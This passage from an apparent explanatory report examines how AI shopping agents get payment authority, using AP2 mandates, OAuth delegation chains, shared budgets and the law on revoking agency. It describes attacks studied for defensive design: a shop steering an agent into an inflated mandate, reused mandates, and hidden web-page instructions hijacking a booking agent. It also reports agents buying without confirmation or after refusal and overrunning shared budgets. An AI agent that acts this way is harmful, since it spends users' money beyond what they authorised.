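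The split into two mandates also protects Ana's privacy. Her wallet receives the price and the payee but not her destination. The airline sees what she may buy but isn't supposed to see her €400 limit, because it might then raise the fare. An airline that processes its own payments would see the limit anyway. If Ana accepts three airlines, the assistant can reveal the name of the one it is dealing with and withhold the other two.

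A wallet company could try to work out what was ordered by computing the hashes of likely orders and comparing them with the one in the payment mandate. To prevent this, AP2 requires the airline to use a signing method with a random component, or to add random data in some other way, so that identical orders have different hashes.

AP2 allows Ana's mandate to be signed in two ways. In the first, she has a credential from an issuer that the airline and the wallet trust, and she signs with her own key. In the second, the assistant's provider shows her the mandate in its app and signs with the provider's key. The airline and the wallet then have only the provider's word that Ana agreed, which is weak evidence if she and the provider later disagree about what she approved. The electricity company also keeps the evidence against her, but her eight-week refund doesn't depend on what the form says.

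The first version of AP2 had three mandates, as Mehrotra explained in *Agent Payments Protocol* (2025), an article for PayPal's developers. When the user was present, the shop and the user both signed a Cart Mandate. An Intent Mandate held conditions for a later purchase, such as a budget, product categories or timing. A small Payment Mandate let the bank and the card network see that an agent was involved and whether the user was present. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond the Mandate*, a security analysis of version 0.2, that the first version focused on purchases with the user present. Version 0.2 specifies how purchases work when the user is absent and adds defences against reuse of a mandate.

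### Verifiable Intent and the FIDO Alliance

Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent together with Google and published it in March 2026. It strengthens the evidence that the user agreed, using up to three layers of signatures. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), the introduction to the draft specification, describes them:

- The company behind the user's card signs the first layer, which lasts about a year. It contains details such as Ana's email address and the last four digits of her card, and it vouches for a key on her phone.
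- Ana's phone signs the second layer with that key. If she is present, this layer contains the finished purchase and lasts about 15 minutes. If she is absent, it contains her limits and the agent's key, and lasts between one and 30 days.
- The agent signs the third layer, which exists only when the user is absent. It contains the final purchase and lasts about five minutes. One half goes to the card network and the other to the shop.

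The first layer is the important addition because it lets a bank check Ana's approval without trusting the assistant's provider. Under AP2 alone, that provider may be the one that signs her limits. With Verifiable Intent, the signature comes from a key that her card company has linked to her.

Google and Mastercard have given both designs to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, which replace passwords. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, calls AP2 the coordination layer and Verifiable Intent the evidence layer. AP2 standardises how a user's permission is defined and communicated, and Verifiable Intent standardises how others verify it. The alliance's working groups on payments and on authentication for agents are continuing the work on AP2. Kaushik worries mainly that, without a common standard, companies will express the same permission in incompatible ways.

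### Three tickets to Lisbon

Suppose that Ana wants to visit a friend in May but doesn't mention the date. She tells her assistant only: "Book me a return flight to Lisbon, €400 at most." The assistant could write this as the following limits:

| Limit | Value | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Item | One return ticket to Lisbon | Airline |
| Shop | Either of two named airlines | Airline |
| Amount | At most 40,000 euro cents | Digital wallet |
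| Payee | The same two airlines | Digital wallet |
| Card | Ana's usual card | Digital wallet |
| Expiry | Midnight tonight | Both |

Ana reads this on the approval screen, sees nothing wrong and approves it. The assistant then finds three tickets. To keep the example simple, each airline uses one product code for all its return tickets to Lisbon.

| Check | May, €385 | May, €430 | June, €310 |
|---|---|---|---|
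| Valid signatures, not expired | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Acceptable airline and item | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Acceptable payee and card | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| At most €400 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Result | Wallet pays | Wallet refuses | Wallet pays |

The wallet blocks the €430 ticket even if the assistant has been hijacked. But the June ticket passes every check, even though it is useless to Ana. It is also the cheapest of the three, so an assistant trying to save her money would probably choose it.

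Ana's signature proves that she agreed to the limits in the mandate, but not that those limits captured everything she wanted. A human travel adviser would have asked when she wanted to fly, and a court could consider what the adviser reasonably understood from their conversation. But the airline and the wallet can compare the ticket only with the mandate.

In the original story, Ana did state a date, but AP2 might not have helped. Version 0.2 defines ten types of limit, but none for a travel date. Its "execution date" limit controls when the payment takes place. Verifiable Intent appears to have the same gap. A draft published through the IETF, an internet standards body, lists Verifiable Intent's limits as merchants, items, payees, amounts, budgets, repeat payments and a link between the two mandates.

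There are two ways to add the date. An airline could give each flight its own product code, and the assistant could list only the codes for the right weekend. Alternatively, the industry could define a new type of limit for travel dates, which AP2 allows if somebody specifies its name, format and the rule for checking it. Both methods work only if the assistant interprets "second weekend in May" correctly. If it writes the dates of the third weekend into the mandate, the airline will enforce the wrong dates unless Ana notices the mistake on the approval screen.

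Product descriptions pose a similar problem. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026), which introduces Verifiable Intent for Mastercard, mentions an agent that buys an item in the right size. But in the draft specification, size, colour, brand and product name are for information only. A shop can enforce the size if the product code includes it, as in AP2's example of a women's size 9 trainer. If the same code covers every size of a model, a shoe in the wrong size would pass the check.

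AP2 offers a partial remedy. A shop that isn't sure an order meets the user's needs can refuse to continue until the user confirms. An airline that received Ana's mandate for a non-refundable ticket with no date could ask whether June suits her. Asking would take little work, but the airline might lose the sale, so it may not bother unless it would otherwise have to pay for the mistake.

### Turning a sentence into limits

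AP2 requires the shopping agent to turn Ana's sentence into limits. It doesn't specify how the agent works out what the user wants, but the agent must repeat its interpretation of the request back to the user. One threat Aviv and colleagues list is that an agent fills in missing limits itself instead of asking, which can make a mandate too broad.

Nobody seems to have measured how often agents make mistakes when they write payment mandates. The closest figures come from cloud computing, where customers describe the performance they need and software turns the description into technical limits. *Intent Engine* (2026) tested this on 716 requests, some deliberately invalid. A language model with a simple prompt had a combined error rate of 0.60, the sum of 0.30 for limits that the request didn't support, 0.20 for missing or wrong values, and 0.10 for limits in an invalid format. The paper's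 own specialised system reduced the total to 0.09.

Missing or wrong values made up nearly all of that remaining 0.09. They are the worst kind of error for payments because software can reject a limit in an invalid format but will accept €4,000 in place of €400. Even AP2's documentation contains a similar mistake. Its rule for the maximum amount requires a whole number of cents, but the example beside it gives 100.50 dollars. A program that applied the rule would read the example as about one dollar.

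Tests of shopping agents measure a related skill, whether an agent respects the requirements in a request. The agents tested in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025) sometimes misread "less than" as "equal to". If asked for a ticket under €400, an assistant with this fault would look for one that costs exactly €400.

Errors also add up as a request gets longer, because an order is right only if it meets every requirement. In *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), agents filling a shopping basket within a budget missed about 5% of individual requirements in simple tasks and 6.6% in complicated ones. If an agent had a 5% chance of missing each of ten independent requirements, it would get the whole order right only about 60% of the time.

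*EComAgentBench* (2026) comes closer to Ana's June ticket because its 662 tasks leave some of the user's wishes out of the request. The agent has to infer them from a description of the user or ask about them. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 57.1% of the tasks. One of the smaller models met 69% of the requirements stated in the request, but only 43% of those in the user's description and 45% of those it had to ask about. Newer models probably do better on all three. But any remaining gap between stated and hidden wishes will matter, because a mandate can't enforce a wish that the agent never discovers.

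Mandates are better at stopping an agent that buys too hastily. *ShopSimulator* (2026) found that nearly 80% of Claude Sonnet 4's errors at the moment of purchase were orders it placed without confirming the details or after the user had refused. If Ana had to sign a closed mandate for each purchase, an agent could not complete either kind of order by itself.

### Attacks before the signature

An attacker can also exploit the step that turns a user's sentence into limits. Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight as high risk in at least one type of system. They found no complete public deployment to examine, so they built a test system and demonstrated all eight there. This shows that the attacks are possible, but not how often they would succeed against a real company.

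In one demonstration, a user asks for a camera costing at most $50. A dishonest shop writes in its product information that the purchase may need a spending limit of up to $80, and that the payee will be settled at checkout. The shopping agent drafts a mandate with an $80 maximum and no restriction on the payee. A second agent is supposed to catch such changes, but an update has loosened its instructions, and it accepts the shop's explanation. The user sees a camera with an expected price of $50, gets no warning and approves. The shop then charges $80.

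Every signature in this purchase is valid, and $80 is within the limit the user signed. AP2 worked as designed, but the shop had influenced the limit before the user saw it.

Aviv and colleagues propose that the approval screen display the exact maximum, point out any missing restriction on the payee, and reject a maximum above the user's own limit. The last check is harder because the screen isn't allowed to use a language model, so it can't work out the limit from a conversation. Ana would probably have to type "400" into a field herself. That is slightly less convenient than talking to an assistant, but it would remove the translation error and the shop's opportunity to interfere, at least for the amount.

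### Using a mandate twice

Other attacks reuse a genuine mandate. Someone with access to a company's error logs might find a mandate there and resubmit it. Reuse can also happen without an attacker. If an agent sends a payment request and gets no answer, it may send the request again even though the first one went through.

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) simulated attacks on payment mandates in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, a study done at eBay using the first version of AP2. The attacks repeated a mandate in the same purchase or redirected it to another purchase. A checker that tested only the signature and the expiry date stopped none of them.

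The fix adds two checks. First, the checker computes a hash of the task, the agent, the shop and the permitted action, and compares it with the hash in the mandate. This stops anyone from using the mandate elsewhere. Second, each mandate contains a number that works only once. In a single step, the checker looks the number up in a register and records it, so two copies of a mandate arriving together can't both succeed.

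With both checks, the system stopped every simulated attack and rejected no legitimate payments. At 10,000 payments a second, checking took about 3.8 milliseconds per payment, and the register used at most about 12 megabytes of memory. The perfect score is unsurprising, because the researchers tested fixed rules against the attacks those rules were designed to stop. The finding that neither check was enough alone is more informative. Single use stopped repeated payments but not redirected ones, and the hash did the opposite. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't help when someone manipulates an agent into obtaining a valid mandate for the wrong purchase.

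The register stays small because it deletes each number after about a minute. This is safe only because the checker also rejects mandates older than that. A closed mandate can expire this quickly because the agent signs it just before paying. Ana's open mandate is valid until midnight, so somebody has to keep a record until then of whether the assistant has already used it.

Version 0.2 gives this duty mainly to the shopping agent, which must not sign a second closed mandate under the same open one until a receipt shows that the first purchase failed. The wallet, the card network and the payment processor may reject overlapping mandates, but they don't have to. Relying on the agent is odd for a protocol that treats every agent as a possible attacker. A hijacked assistant could buy a €390 ticket from each of Ana's two airlines, and each purchase would be within her €400 limit. AP2 suggests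 that ordinary code should guard the agent's key, which would help if the provider builds it properly. But both payments are visible to Ana's wallet, so the check naturally belongs there. Judging by the eBay simulation, making it compulsory would add very little overhead.

Aviv and colleagues rate reuse as less risky than feeding the agent misleading information before the user signs. On a scale from 0 to 10, reuse scores 6.3 with a single shopping agent and 6.7 with several, just under the high-risk threshold of 7.0, while misleading the agent scores 7.2. Each score is essentially the average of a conventional security rating and a rating of how much the AI's own behaviour contributes. On the conventional rating alone, reuse is more serious, at 8.9 against 8.3. A bank that cares mainly about lost money may reasonably prefer the conventional ranking.

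Sellers can also lose money when a payment is reused. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) describes how a seller that doesn't record which payments it has honoured may deliver the same service several times for a single payment. An automatic retry is enough to trigger the extra deliveries.

*Provable Authority*, a paper by the company ChainIT about its own product, describes a system that reserves the amount of each payment from the remaining budget. It then issues a credential that works once, for that exact transaction. If the assistant tried to buy two €390 tickets at the same moment, the first request would leave only €10 of Ana's €400 and the second would fail. Reservations matter more when several agents share one limit.

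## Passing authority through chains of agents

Ana gave her instructions to one agent, and another agent bought the ticket. AP2 does not yet cover handoffs between agents, so the airline needs some other way to connect the agent at its checkout with Ana and her limits. Law and banking have long faced the same problem with intermediaries who use other intermediaries.

### Sub-agents, correspondent banks and the Travel Rule

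The law of agency starts from the maxim that a delegate may not delegate. Suppose Ana hires Rui, the travel adviser, and Rui asks Sofia, a freelancer, to buy the ticket. Ana chose Rui for his judgement and never agreed to rely on Sofia's, so Sofia has authority to bind Ana only if Ana allowed Rui to use helpers. Rui can sometimes infer this permission from the customs of his trade, or from the task itself if Sofia only has to type in details he has chosen. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act is stricter. Under the Act, an agent may delegate, like making gifts, only if the power of attorney expressly allows it.

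With that permission, Sofia becomes a sub-agent. Her purchases bind Ana, she owes duties to both Ana and Rui, and Rui is responsible to Ana for her mistakes. Ana can therefore complain to the person she hired, even if she has never heard of Sofia. An AI agent can't be a sub-agent in this sense, but the assistant's provider could accept Rui's role and be responsible to Ana for the booking agents the assistant chooses.

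Banks face a similar problem when they serve other banks. A small bank that can't make dollar payments itself may open an account with a large bank in New York, its correspondent, and send its customers' payments through that account. The correspondent then handles money for thousands of people it has never checked. International standards require it to examine the small bank, including its ownership, supervision and the quality of its customer checks, and to monitor the payments. They don't generally require it to check each of the small bank's customers.

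An airline could do the same by vetting the assistant's provider and relying on it to vet the booking agents. But large banks closed many correspondent accounts in the 2010s, partly because the fees did not justify the risk of penalties for customers they couldn't see. The number of correspondent relationships fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018. Small providers of agents could lose access in the same way.

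Since the 1990s, the Travel Rule in the United States has required the sender's bank to pass the sender's name, address and account number to the next bank with any transfer of $3,000 or more. That bank must pass them on in turn. The international version of the rule has covered cryptocurrency firms since 2019. Each bank in the chain can check the names against sanctions lists, and investigators can use the records to trace the money.

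Ana's ticket would fall outside the rule because it costs too little and because the international standard exempts card purchases if the card number accompanies the payment. The rule would also be of limited use to the airline, since it requires firms to pass on names but not permissions. It also relies on supervisors who can punish any firm in the chain for removing a name, and a booking agent's provider may have no supervisor.

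### Whose name is on the token

Many technical proposals for agents build on *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues for swapping one access token for another. The standard distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the booking agent gets a token that identifies it as Ana, and the airline can't tell the two apart. Under delegation, the token names both Ana and the agent acting for her.

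An exchange that results in delegation works as follows:

1. The booking agent receives a token that represents Ana from the assistant.
2. It sends this token to an authorisation server, the computer that issues tokens, together with another token that identifies the booking agent itself.
3. The server checks both tokens and decides what the booking agent may do.
4. The server issues a new token, which can have narrower permissions and a shorter life. In the standard's own example, it lasts one minute.

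Suppose the booking agent then passes the final step to a specialised ticketing agent. There are now three links between Ana and the airline, and the relevant part of the token looks like this:

```json
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "ticketing-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "booking-agent",
      "act": {
        "sub": "assistant"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The first "sub", for subject, is Ana. Each "act", for actor, contains an agent, with the most recent one on the outside. The ticketing agent is acting now. It got the job from the booking agent, which got it from the assistant.

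*Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a critique from February 2026, quotes the standard's rule that a service deciding on access must ignore the earlier actors in this history, who are "informational only". The airline should therefore base its decision on Ana and the ticketing agent. The standard also doesn't require anyone to sign each step separately, so the history is only as reliable as the servers that copied it from token to token.

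Jones and colleagues let the authorisation server decide whether to name both parties. They also note that an exchange creates no tight link between the old token and the new one, which makes it harder to cancel a whole chain. Otsuka and colleagues found that OAuth without such extensions leads agents to replay the user's own token or use broad shared keys.

South and colleagues proposed a stronger connection in January 2025, using three tokens:

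- The user's ID token is the same kind that people already use to log in to websites. It comes from a login service that has authenticated Ana.
- The agent-ID token identifies the assistant and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- Ana signs the delegation token herself. It contains her limits, an expiry time and references to the other two tokens, such as their hashes.

An airline that trusts the login service can verify all three. If somebody substituted a different agent's ID, its hash wouldn't match the one Ana signed. But Ana probably wouldn't want to sign another token for every booking agent her assistant finds, so somebody else has to vouch for the later links in the chain.

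In 2026, engineers sent the IETF a series of proposals for those links. Anyone can post such a draft, and it lapses after six months unless renewed. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors include engineers at OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and Okta, argues that no new protocol is needed. It puts the user and the agent in separate fields of the token and requires services to consider both.

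Others think the existing parts don't fit together well enough. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, points out that different kinds of token have no consistent way to represent an actor. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, propose a separate field for a verifiable record of every handover.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) offers six formats because companies disagree about how much of a chain to reveal. A service may see the whole chain, part of it or only the current actor, and in each case the chain may be declared or cryptographically verified. A booking company might prefer to hide its suppliers from the airline. This protects its business but leaves the airline with less evidence when a ticket is wrong.

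### Narrowing a token without asking the issuer

Contacting an authorisation server at every hand-over takes time, and agents from different companies may not share a server. Macaroons, a type of token that researchers at Google introduced in 2014, let the holder add restrictions without contacting anyone.

Suppose Ana's digital wallet issues a macaroon to her assistant. The wallet has a secret key, K, and uses a one-way function, H, whose result nobody can feasibly work backwards from. It computes a code from the key and the token's number:

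t₀ = H(K, token number)

The assistant receives the number and t₀. It wants the booking agent to spend at most €350, so it computes another code:

t₁ = H(t₀, "at most €350")

It gives the booking agent the number, the new limit and t₁, but keeps t₀ to itself. The booking agent can add "before 8 p.m." in the same way, but it can't remove the €350 limit because that would require t₀. When somebody presents the token, the wallet repeats the calculations from K and checks that the final code matches.

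This works well if only the wallet checks tokens. If the airline has to check them too, it needs K, and anyone with K can create new tokens. *Agent Delegation Chain* (Asor, 2026) mentions this drawback and compares macaroons with Biscuit, a newer design that avoids the shared secret but has its own data format and rule language, neither of which is an IETF standard.

Several drafts would add the same ability to OAuth. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) describes tokens that list the tools an agent may use and the inputs it may give them. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ties each token to a key that its holder can use to sign a narrower token for the next agent.

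All these designs depend on attenuation, the rule that authority may shrink but never grow when somebody passes it on. Let A(0) be the set of acts that Ana permitted, and A(i) the set that remains after i hand-overs. The rule is:

A(i+1) ⊆ A(i)

An agent may do only what the agent before it could do. A checker that applies this rule to each link can conclude that A(n) ⊆ A(0), so the last agent has no permission that Ana did not give. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) requires this check for the whole chain. Asor's revised draft, *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, lets any service perform the check offline, back to a root it trusts.

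Attenuation could have prevented Ana's original problem. If the booking agent had changed the second weekend to the third, the check would have failed, because the third weekend is not part of the second. But this works only for structured limits such as dates. Software can't reliably decide whether "a reasonable hotel near the centre" is narrower than "a nice hotel in Lisbon". South and colleagues consider plain-language permissions too imprecise to enforce on their own, so they propose having a language model translate them into structured limits on resources, such as accounts or websites, for the user to approve.

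A detail missing from the token may get lost when one agent hands over to another, and more careful reasoning later won't recover it. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, tested this with 40 tasks in which an OpenAI model had to work out the current version of a shared setting from a log of changes. The model solved all 40 when it could see the last change. When that change was hidden, it solved between 12 and 17, close to the one in three expected from guessing. Thinking longer, adding a reviewing agent and taking a majority vote did not significantly help. Adding one sentence with the missing fact brought the score back to 40.

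In a companion study, Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, assumed in 76 of 80 tasks that the hidden change had made no difference. A booking agent that never received Ana's date would also have to make an assumption, unless it could ask the assistant.

### Three agents with €400 each

Suppose the dates do reach every agent intact. Ana's assistant wants a fare quickly, so it asks three booking agents to find and buy a ticket, giving each agent a limit of €400. No limit exceeds Ana's own, so every attenuation check passes. Each agent buys a €400 ticket, and Ana spends €1,200.

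The checks test three separate conditions:

x₁ ≤ 400, x₂ ≤ 400, x₃ ≤ 400

Ana wanted a limit on the total:

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 400

Comparing each agent's limit with Ana's can't establish this, however many signatures the tokens have. A limit of one ticket has the same flaw, since each agent would buy one and stay within its limit. Passing on a narrower token also doesn't reduce what the original token allows, so the assistant could still spend another €400 itself.

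At least one protocol leaves the problem open on purpose. In *AIP* (2026), a system for verifying delegation between agents, the budget in a token is a ceiling for that token, not a running balance, so the software that runs the agents has to track the total. Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that narrowing permissions alone can't keep total spending within budget, because two agents may hold the same permission when there is only enough money left for one of them to use it.

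Overspending by agents is already a practical problem. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed cases from 21 software projects for building agents. These cases involve bills for using AI models, not purchases from shops. Because Khan looked for overruns, the collection doesn't show how common they are. The wider catalogue, which also includes reports of missing safeguards, links 11 entries to agents drawing on the same budget at the same time.

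Telling the agents about the shared limit may not be enough to keep them within it. Heng gave a team of three agents a programming task and a joint budget of 20 commands. In five runs without enforcement, the team issued between 57 and 72 commands. When the agents could see the current count, the median fell from 70 to 29, but four of five runs still went over budget. When software refused the 21st command, every run stopped at 20. Each setting had only five runs, and the budget limited commands rather than spending, but the differences are large enough to take seriously.

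### Splitting, counting and reserving

For a single plane ticket, the assistant should probably keep the authority to spend. The three booking agents could search and report back, and only the assistant would pay. This takes slightly longer, and a cheap fare may sell out in the meantime. *Provable Authority* uses a similar restriction in an invented example, in which a finance director lets a procurement agent pay suppliers but forbids it to delegate further. Such a restriction would be much less practical for a company with agents that buy supplies in ten offices all day.

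The company could instead split the budget in advance into fixed shares, one for each agent. The agents then don't need to communicate, because the shares can't add up to more than the total. When Heng allowed one agent 14 commands and another 6, none of five runs exceeded the budget and four passed every test of the task. Only two of five runs passed with an enforced shared count, but those runs had to meet an additional requirement, so the comparison doesn't show that splitting is better.

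If the money is split, one agent can run out while another has more than it needs. Splitting wouldn't work at all for Ana, because a third of €400 is about €133, which isn't enough to buy a ticket from anyone.

A shared counter avoids this by letting every agent draw on the same €400. But two agents may both read "€400 left" and each buy a €385 ticket before the counter registers the other's purchase. A lock makes the second agent wait until the first has both read and updated the balance. When Khan reproduced this kind of error in a simple program, the counter allowed overspending in 30 of 30 trials without a lock and in none with one.

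The counter also has to measure what the limit is meant to restrict. In an earlier trial by Heng, an enforced limit of 20 commands made no difference because the software tracked a different internal tally, and the teams issued between 22 and 67. A travel budget could fail in the same way if it counted fares but not baggage fees.

The system in *Provable Authority* instead reserves the money before each payment, so competing requests can't draw on the same balance. Banks do much the same when a hotel places a hold on a guest's card. The money stays in the account, but the guest can't spend it elsewhere. The paper reports no measurements.

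Reservations tie up money, especially when nobody knows the final price. For calls to AI models, Khan found that a simple, cautious estimate reserved four to six times the actual cost. A business that spends $500 a day might have to set aside $3,000. An estimate that adapted to past use reduced the typical reservation to about twice the cost. A nearly exact estimate took roughly 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call. An airline states its fare before the purchase, so Ana's reservation could be exact.

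Deciding when to release a reservation is harder. Zhu and Wang describe a failure that could easily happen to Ana. One booking agent reserves €385 and sends the payment, but the reply gets lost. After a minute, the system assumes the payment failed and releases the money. A second booking agent spends it on another ticket. Then the first payment goes through, and Ana has paid €770.

Their solution is to keep the money locked until there is proof that the payment either happened or can no longer happen. If no proof arrives, the system can write the amount off, but it can't make the money available again. At every moment, the following must hold:

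available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = issued

While the reply is missing, €385 of Ana's budget would be uncertain and €15 would be available, too little for a second booking agent to buy a ticket.

Zhu and Wang prove that total spending stays within the budget despite crashes, repeated messages and lost connections, if every payment goes through a gateway that enforces the rules. Their results in small tests with simulated crashes were consistent with this, but they have not tried the system in a real business. They also prove that when two agents lose contact, no system can leave both free to spend the same unassigned euro and still guarantee that spending stays within the budget.

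| Remedy | Main cost | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | Agents can't use each other's leftover money | 0 of 5 runs over budget (Heng) |
| Shared count that agents can see, without enforcement | Agents may ignore it | 4 of 5 runs over budget (Heng) |
| Shared counter with a lock and enforcement | Agents must stay in contact and wait their turn | 0 of 30 trials over budget (Khan) |
| Reservation before each payment | Money stays locked, sometimes long after a lost reply | 4 to 6 times the actual cost reserved with a simple estimate (Khan) |

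The three booking agents may belong to unconnected companies, so it is unclear who would run the counter. Ana's bank is a good candidate, because every purchase on her card reaches it. A card number with a total limit of €400 would block the purchase of the second ticket even if the agents' tokens allowed it. The limit would not help if one of the agents could also charge her digital wallet or another card.

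### The confused deputy

A program can misuse its authority even if nobody has exceeded a budget or stolen a key. In 1988, the programmer Norm Hardy described how this happened with a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there, but the folder also contained the computer's billing records. Users could choose where the compiler saved its debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file. The compiler overwrote the bills because it had permission to change the file, even though the user didn't.

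Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy. It had its own authority to write to the system folder, and it also acted on users' requests. Nothing in the system connected each request with the authority that should apply to it.

A booking agent could easily end up in the same position. Suppose its company gives it access to every customer's stored card. An attacker opens an ordinary account and asks the agent to pay for a trip with "the card from booking 4471", which is Ana's. If the agent uses the company's access to look up the card, the payment system receives a valid request from a trusted agent. The attacker doesn't need Ana's password or the company's keys. If the agent runs on a language model, the attacker may not need an account either, because hidden instructions on a hotel's web page could have the same effect.

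Checking that authority shrinks along the chain wouldn't catch this attack, because the booking agent used access from its company, not from the attacker. The usual remedy is to make the agent use the authority of whoever made the request. It would then have to present the attacker's token, which doesn't cover Ana's card.

Kasselman and colleagues recommend that a service consider the user as well as the agent before granting access. They also say a tool shouldn't forward the token it received, because the next service could steal or reuse it. Inside a service, a short-lived transaction token can replace the received token. The transaction token fixes details such as the amount, so changing €385 to €3,850 makes it useless. The draft also keeps all credentials away from the language model, so hidden instructions can't make the model reveal them.

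These measures limit the damage but don't remove the problem. If the booking agent reads the hidden instructions while working for Ana, it already has her token, and its use of that token may be technically valid. It could buy worthless travel insurance from the attacker for up to €400. Limiting what it may buy, and from whom, would protect her better than another signature. Kasselman and colleagues also want operators to compare logs from different services for signs of a confused deputy, but the payment may have gone through by the time they find any.

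### What a recorded chain proves

After the purchase for the wrong weekend, Ana, the airline and the providers could compare their records. The most useful record would be the limits each agent signed when it passed on the job. If those limits include a date, seeing where it changed would considerably narrow the search for the cause of the mistake.

| Date in the records | Where the error probably arose |
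|---|---|
| Ana approved the second weekend; the assistant passed on the third | At the assistant |
| The assistant passed on the second; the booking agent passed on the third | At the booking agent |
| All agents passed on the second; the ticket is for the third | At the ticketing agent or the airline |
| Nobody recorded a date | The chain can't locate it |

If the limits Ana approved already included the wrong weekend, all the records will match, and only a recording of her original request could reveal the mistake.

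A signature also shows which key signed a request, but not what led to the signing. The same signed request could result if the booking agent misread the date, followed hidden instructions on a web page or ran on a server that an attacker controlled. To tell these cases apart, an investigator would need the agent's inputs and internal logs, and the provider that made the mistake may hold the only copy. Kasselman and colleagues require logs that reveal tampering and recommend that operators be able to reconstruct the whole chain. A single company can probably arrange this for its own agents, but it is harder when the chain crosses three companies that each have reasons to keep their logs private.

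A chain can also have gaps. If the booking agent gives its login details to another agent instead of delegating properly, that agent impersonates the booking agent and doesn't appear in the record. The airline would see a chain of two agents, although three took part.

For the three €400 tickets, each chain would be complete and correct. Every booking agent received a valid limit, stayed within it and bought the right flight. The assistant erred by giving out €1,200 of spending authority when it had only €400, and an investigator can see that only by comparing the three chains. If the tickets came from three airlines, each airline would have only the chain for its own ticket.

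## Withdrawing an agent's authority

Ana reads the confirmation for the wrong weekend and realises that her assistant is about to book a hotel for the same dates. She tells it to stop. The assistant may stop, but the booking agents it hired still have their tokens, and a hotel that receives one of those tokens cannot tell that Ana has changed her mind.

### When authority ends in law

If Ana had hired Rui, the human travel adviser, she could end his authority at any time by telling him. Under the Restatement rules collected by Open Casebook, she could do this even if she had promised to keep him on until June. The withdrawal takes effect when he has notice of it. His authority also ends, even if she tells him nothing, when circumstances change so much that he should realise she no longer wants the purchase. For example, if Ana was flying to a wedding and it is cancelled, Rui should stop looking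 for flights. An AI agent could in principle work this out from her email, but its token would stay valid.

Ana's death also ends Rui's authority, but only once he has notice of it. If she loses her mental capacity, he keeps his authority until he learns that the loss is permanent or that a court has declared her incapable. Many families avoid this second rule by using a durable power of attorney, which continues when the principal becomes incapacitated.

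Under Utah Code's *Termination of power of attorney or agent's authority* (2024), a power of attorney ends when its purpose is accomplished. It does not end merely because it is old, and signing a new one does not cancel an earlier one unless the new document says so. Similarly, someone who gives an AI agent a new €200 limit could easily assume that it replaces the old €400 limit, when both are still valid.

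Suppose Ana dismisses Rui on Monday, and on Tuesday he buys a ticket from an airline that doesn't know. Ana may still have to pay, because apparent authority lasts as long as the airline can reasonably believe that Rui works for her. The Utah statute protects anyone who relies on a power of attorney in good faith without actual knowledge that it has ended, and the deal also binds the principal's heirs. According to a comment in Justia's *2021 Colorado Code* (2021), the result is the same when the legal agent knows that the principal has died but the other side doesn't. The rule is hard on Ana, but she chose Rui and could have warned the airline, which could not have known.

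Laws differ on how much the other side has to know about the withdrawal. Utah requires actual knowledge. The UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for international commercial contracts, release the principal if the third party "knew or ought to have known", in the text given by UNILEX's *Selected Bibliography by Article*. If a public list showed that Ana had withdrawn the assistant's credential and the hotel never looked, the hotel had no actual knowledge, but it probably ought to have known. The UNIDROIT standard therefore gives businesses a reason to check such lists.

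New York has a special rule for banks, which count as having notice once they have had a reasonable opportunity to act on a written notice received at the office where the account is located (New York State Senate, *Termination or revocation of power of attorney; notice*, 2014). A bank might have a day or two to act on a letter. A court would presumably expect a much faster response to an automated message about an agent that buys something every thirty seconds, but no court seems to have decided how fast.

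All these rules were written for legal agents, but the law treats Ana's assistant as a tool, so telling it to stop is closer to pressing a button than to giving notice. A court would probably consider what the hotel could reasonably believe, and an unexpired mandate signed by Ana is good evidence in the hotel's favour. Her position is even worse if her bank's terms make her prove that she withdrew the assistant's access.

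### Stopping a recurring payment

Payment law gives customers a more practical right because they can go to the bank that holds the money. Suppose an American's assistant signed her up for a meal plan that takes $30 from her bank account each month. Under the federal rule in eCFR's *Preauthorized transfers*, she can stop a payment by telling her bank, orally or in writing, at least three business days before the scheduled date. If she tells the bank orally, it may require written confirmation within 14 days, and her order lapses if she doesn't provide it.

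She can also withdraw her permission for the whole series. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1005.10 Preauthorized Transfers*, says the bank must then block all future payments for that debit. The bank may ask for proof that she told the company, but it may not wait for the company to stop collecting. If the company resubmits a payment that she stopped, the bank must keep blocking it.

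European customers have more time. Under the EU's second payment services directive, Ana can stop a direct debit until the end of the business day before the money is due. But once she has agreed to let a licensed outside firm start a single payment, the directive generally doesn't let her cancel it. Giving an agent access to her bank account would most resemble this second arrangement.

The American right to stop a payment by giving the bank three days' notice covers only payments that recur at fairly regular intervals. A customer could use it to stop paying for a subscription that an agent took out, but not to block an agent's irregular purchases, which can also go through in seconds. The bank's duty is still worth copying in rules for agents, because the bank has to act on the customer's word even if the company collecting the money does nothing.

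### How software learns of a withdrawal

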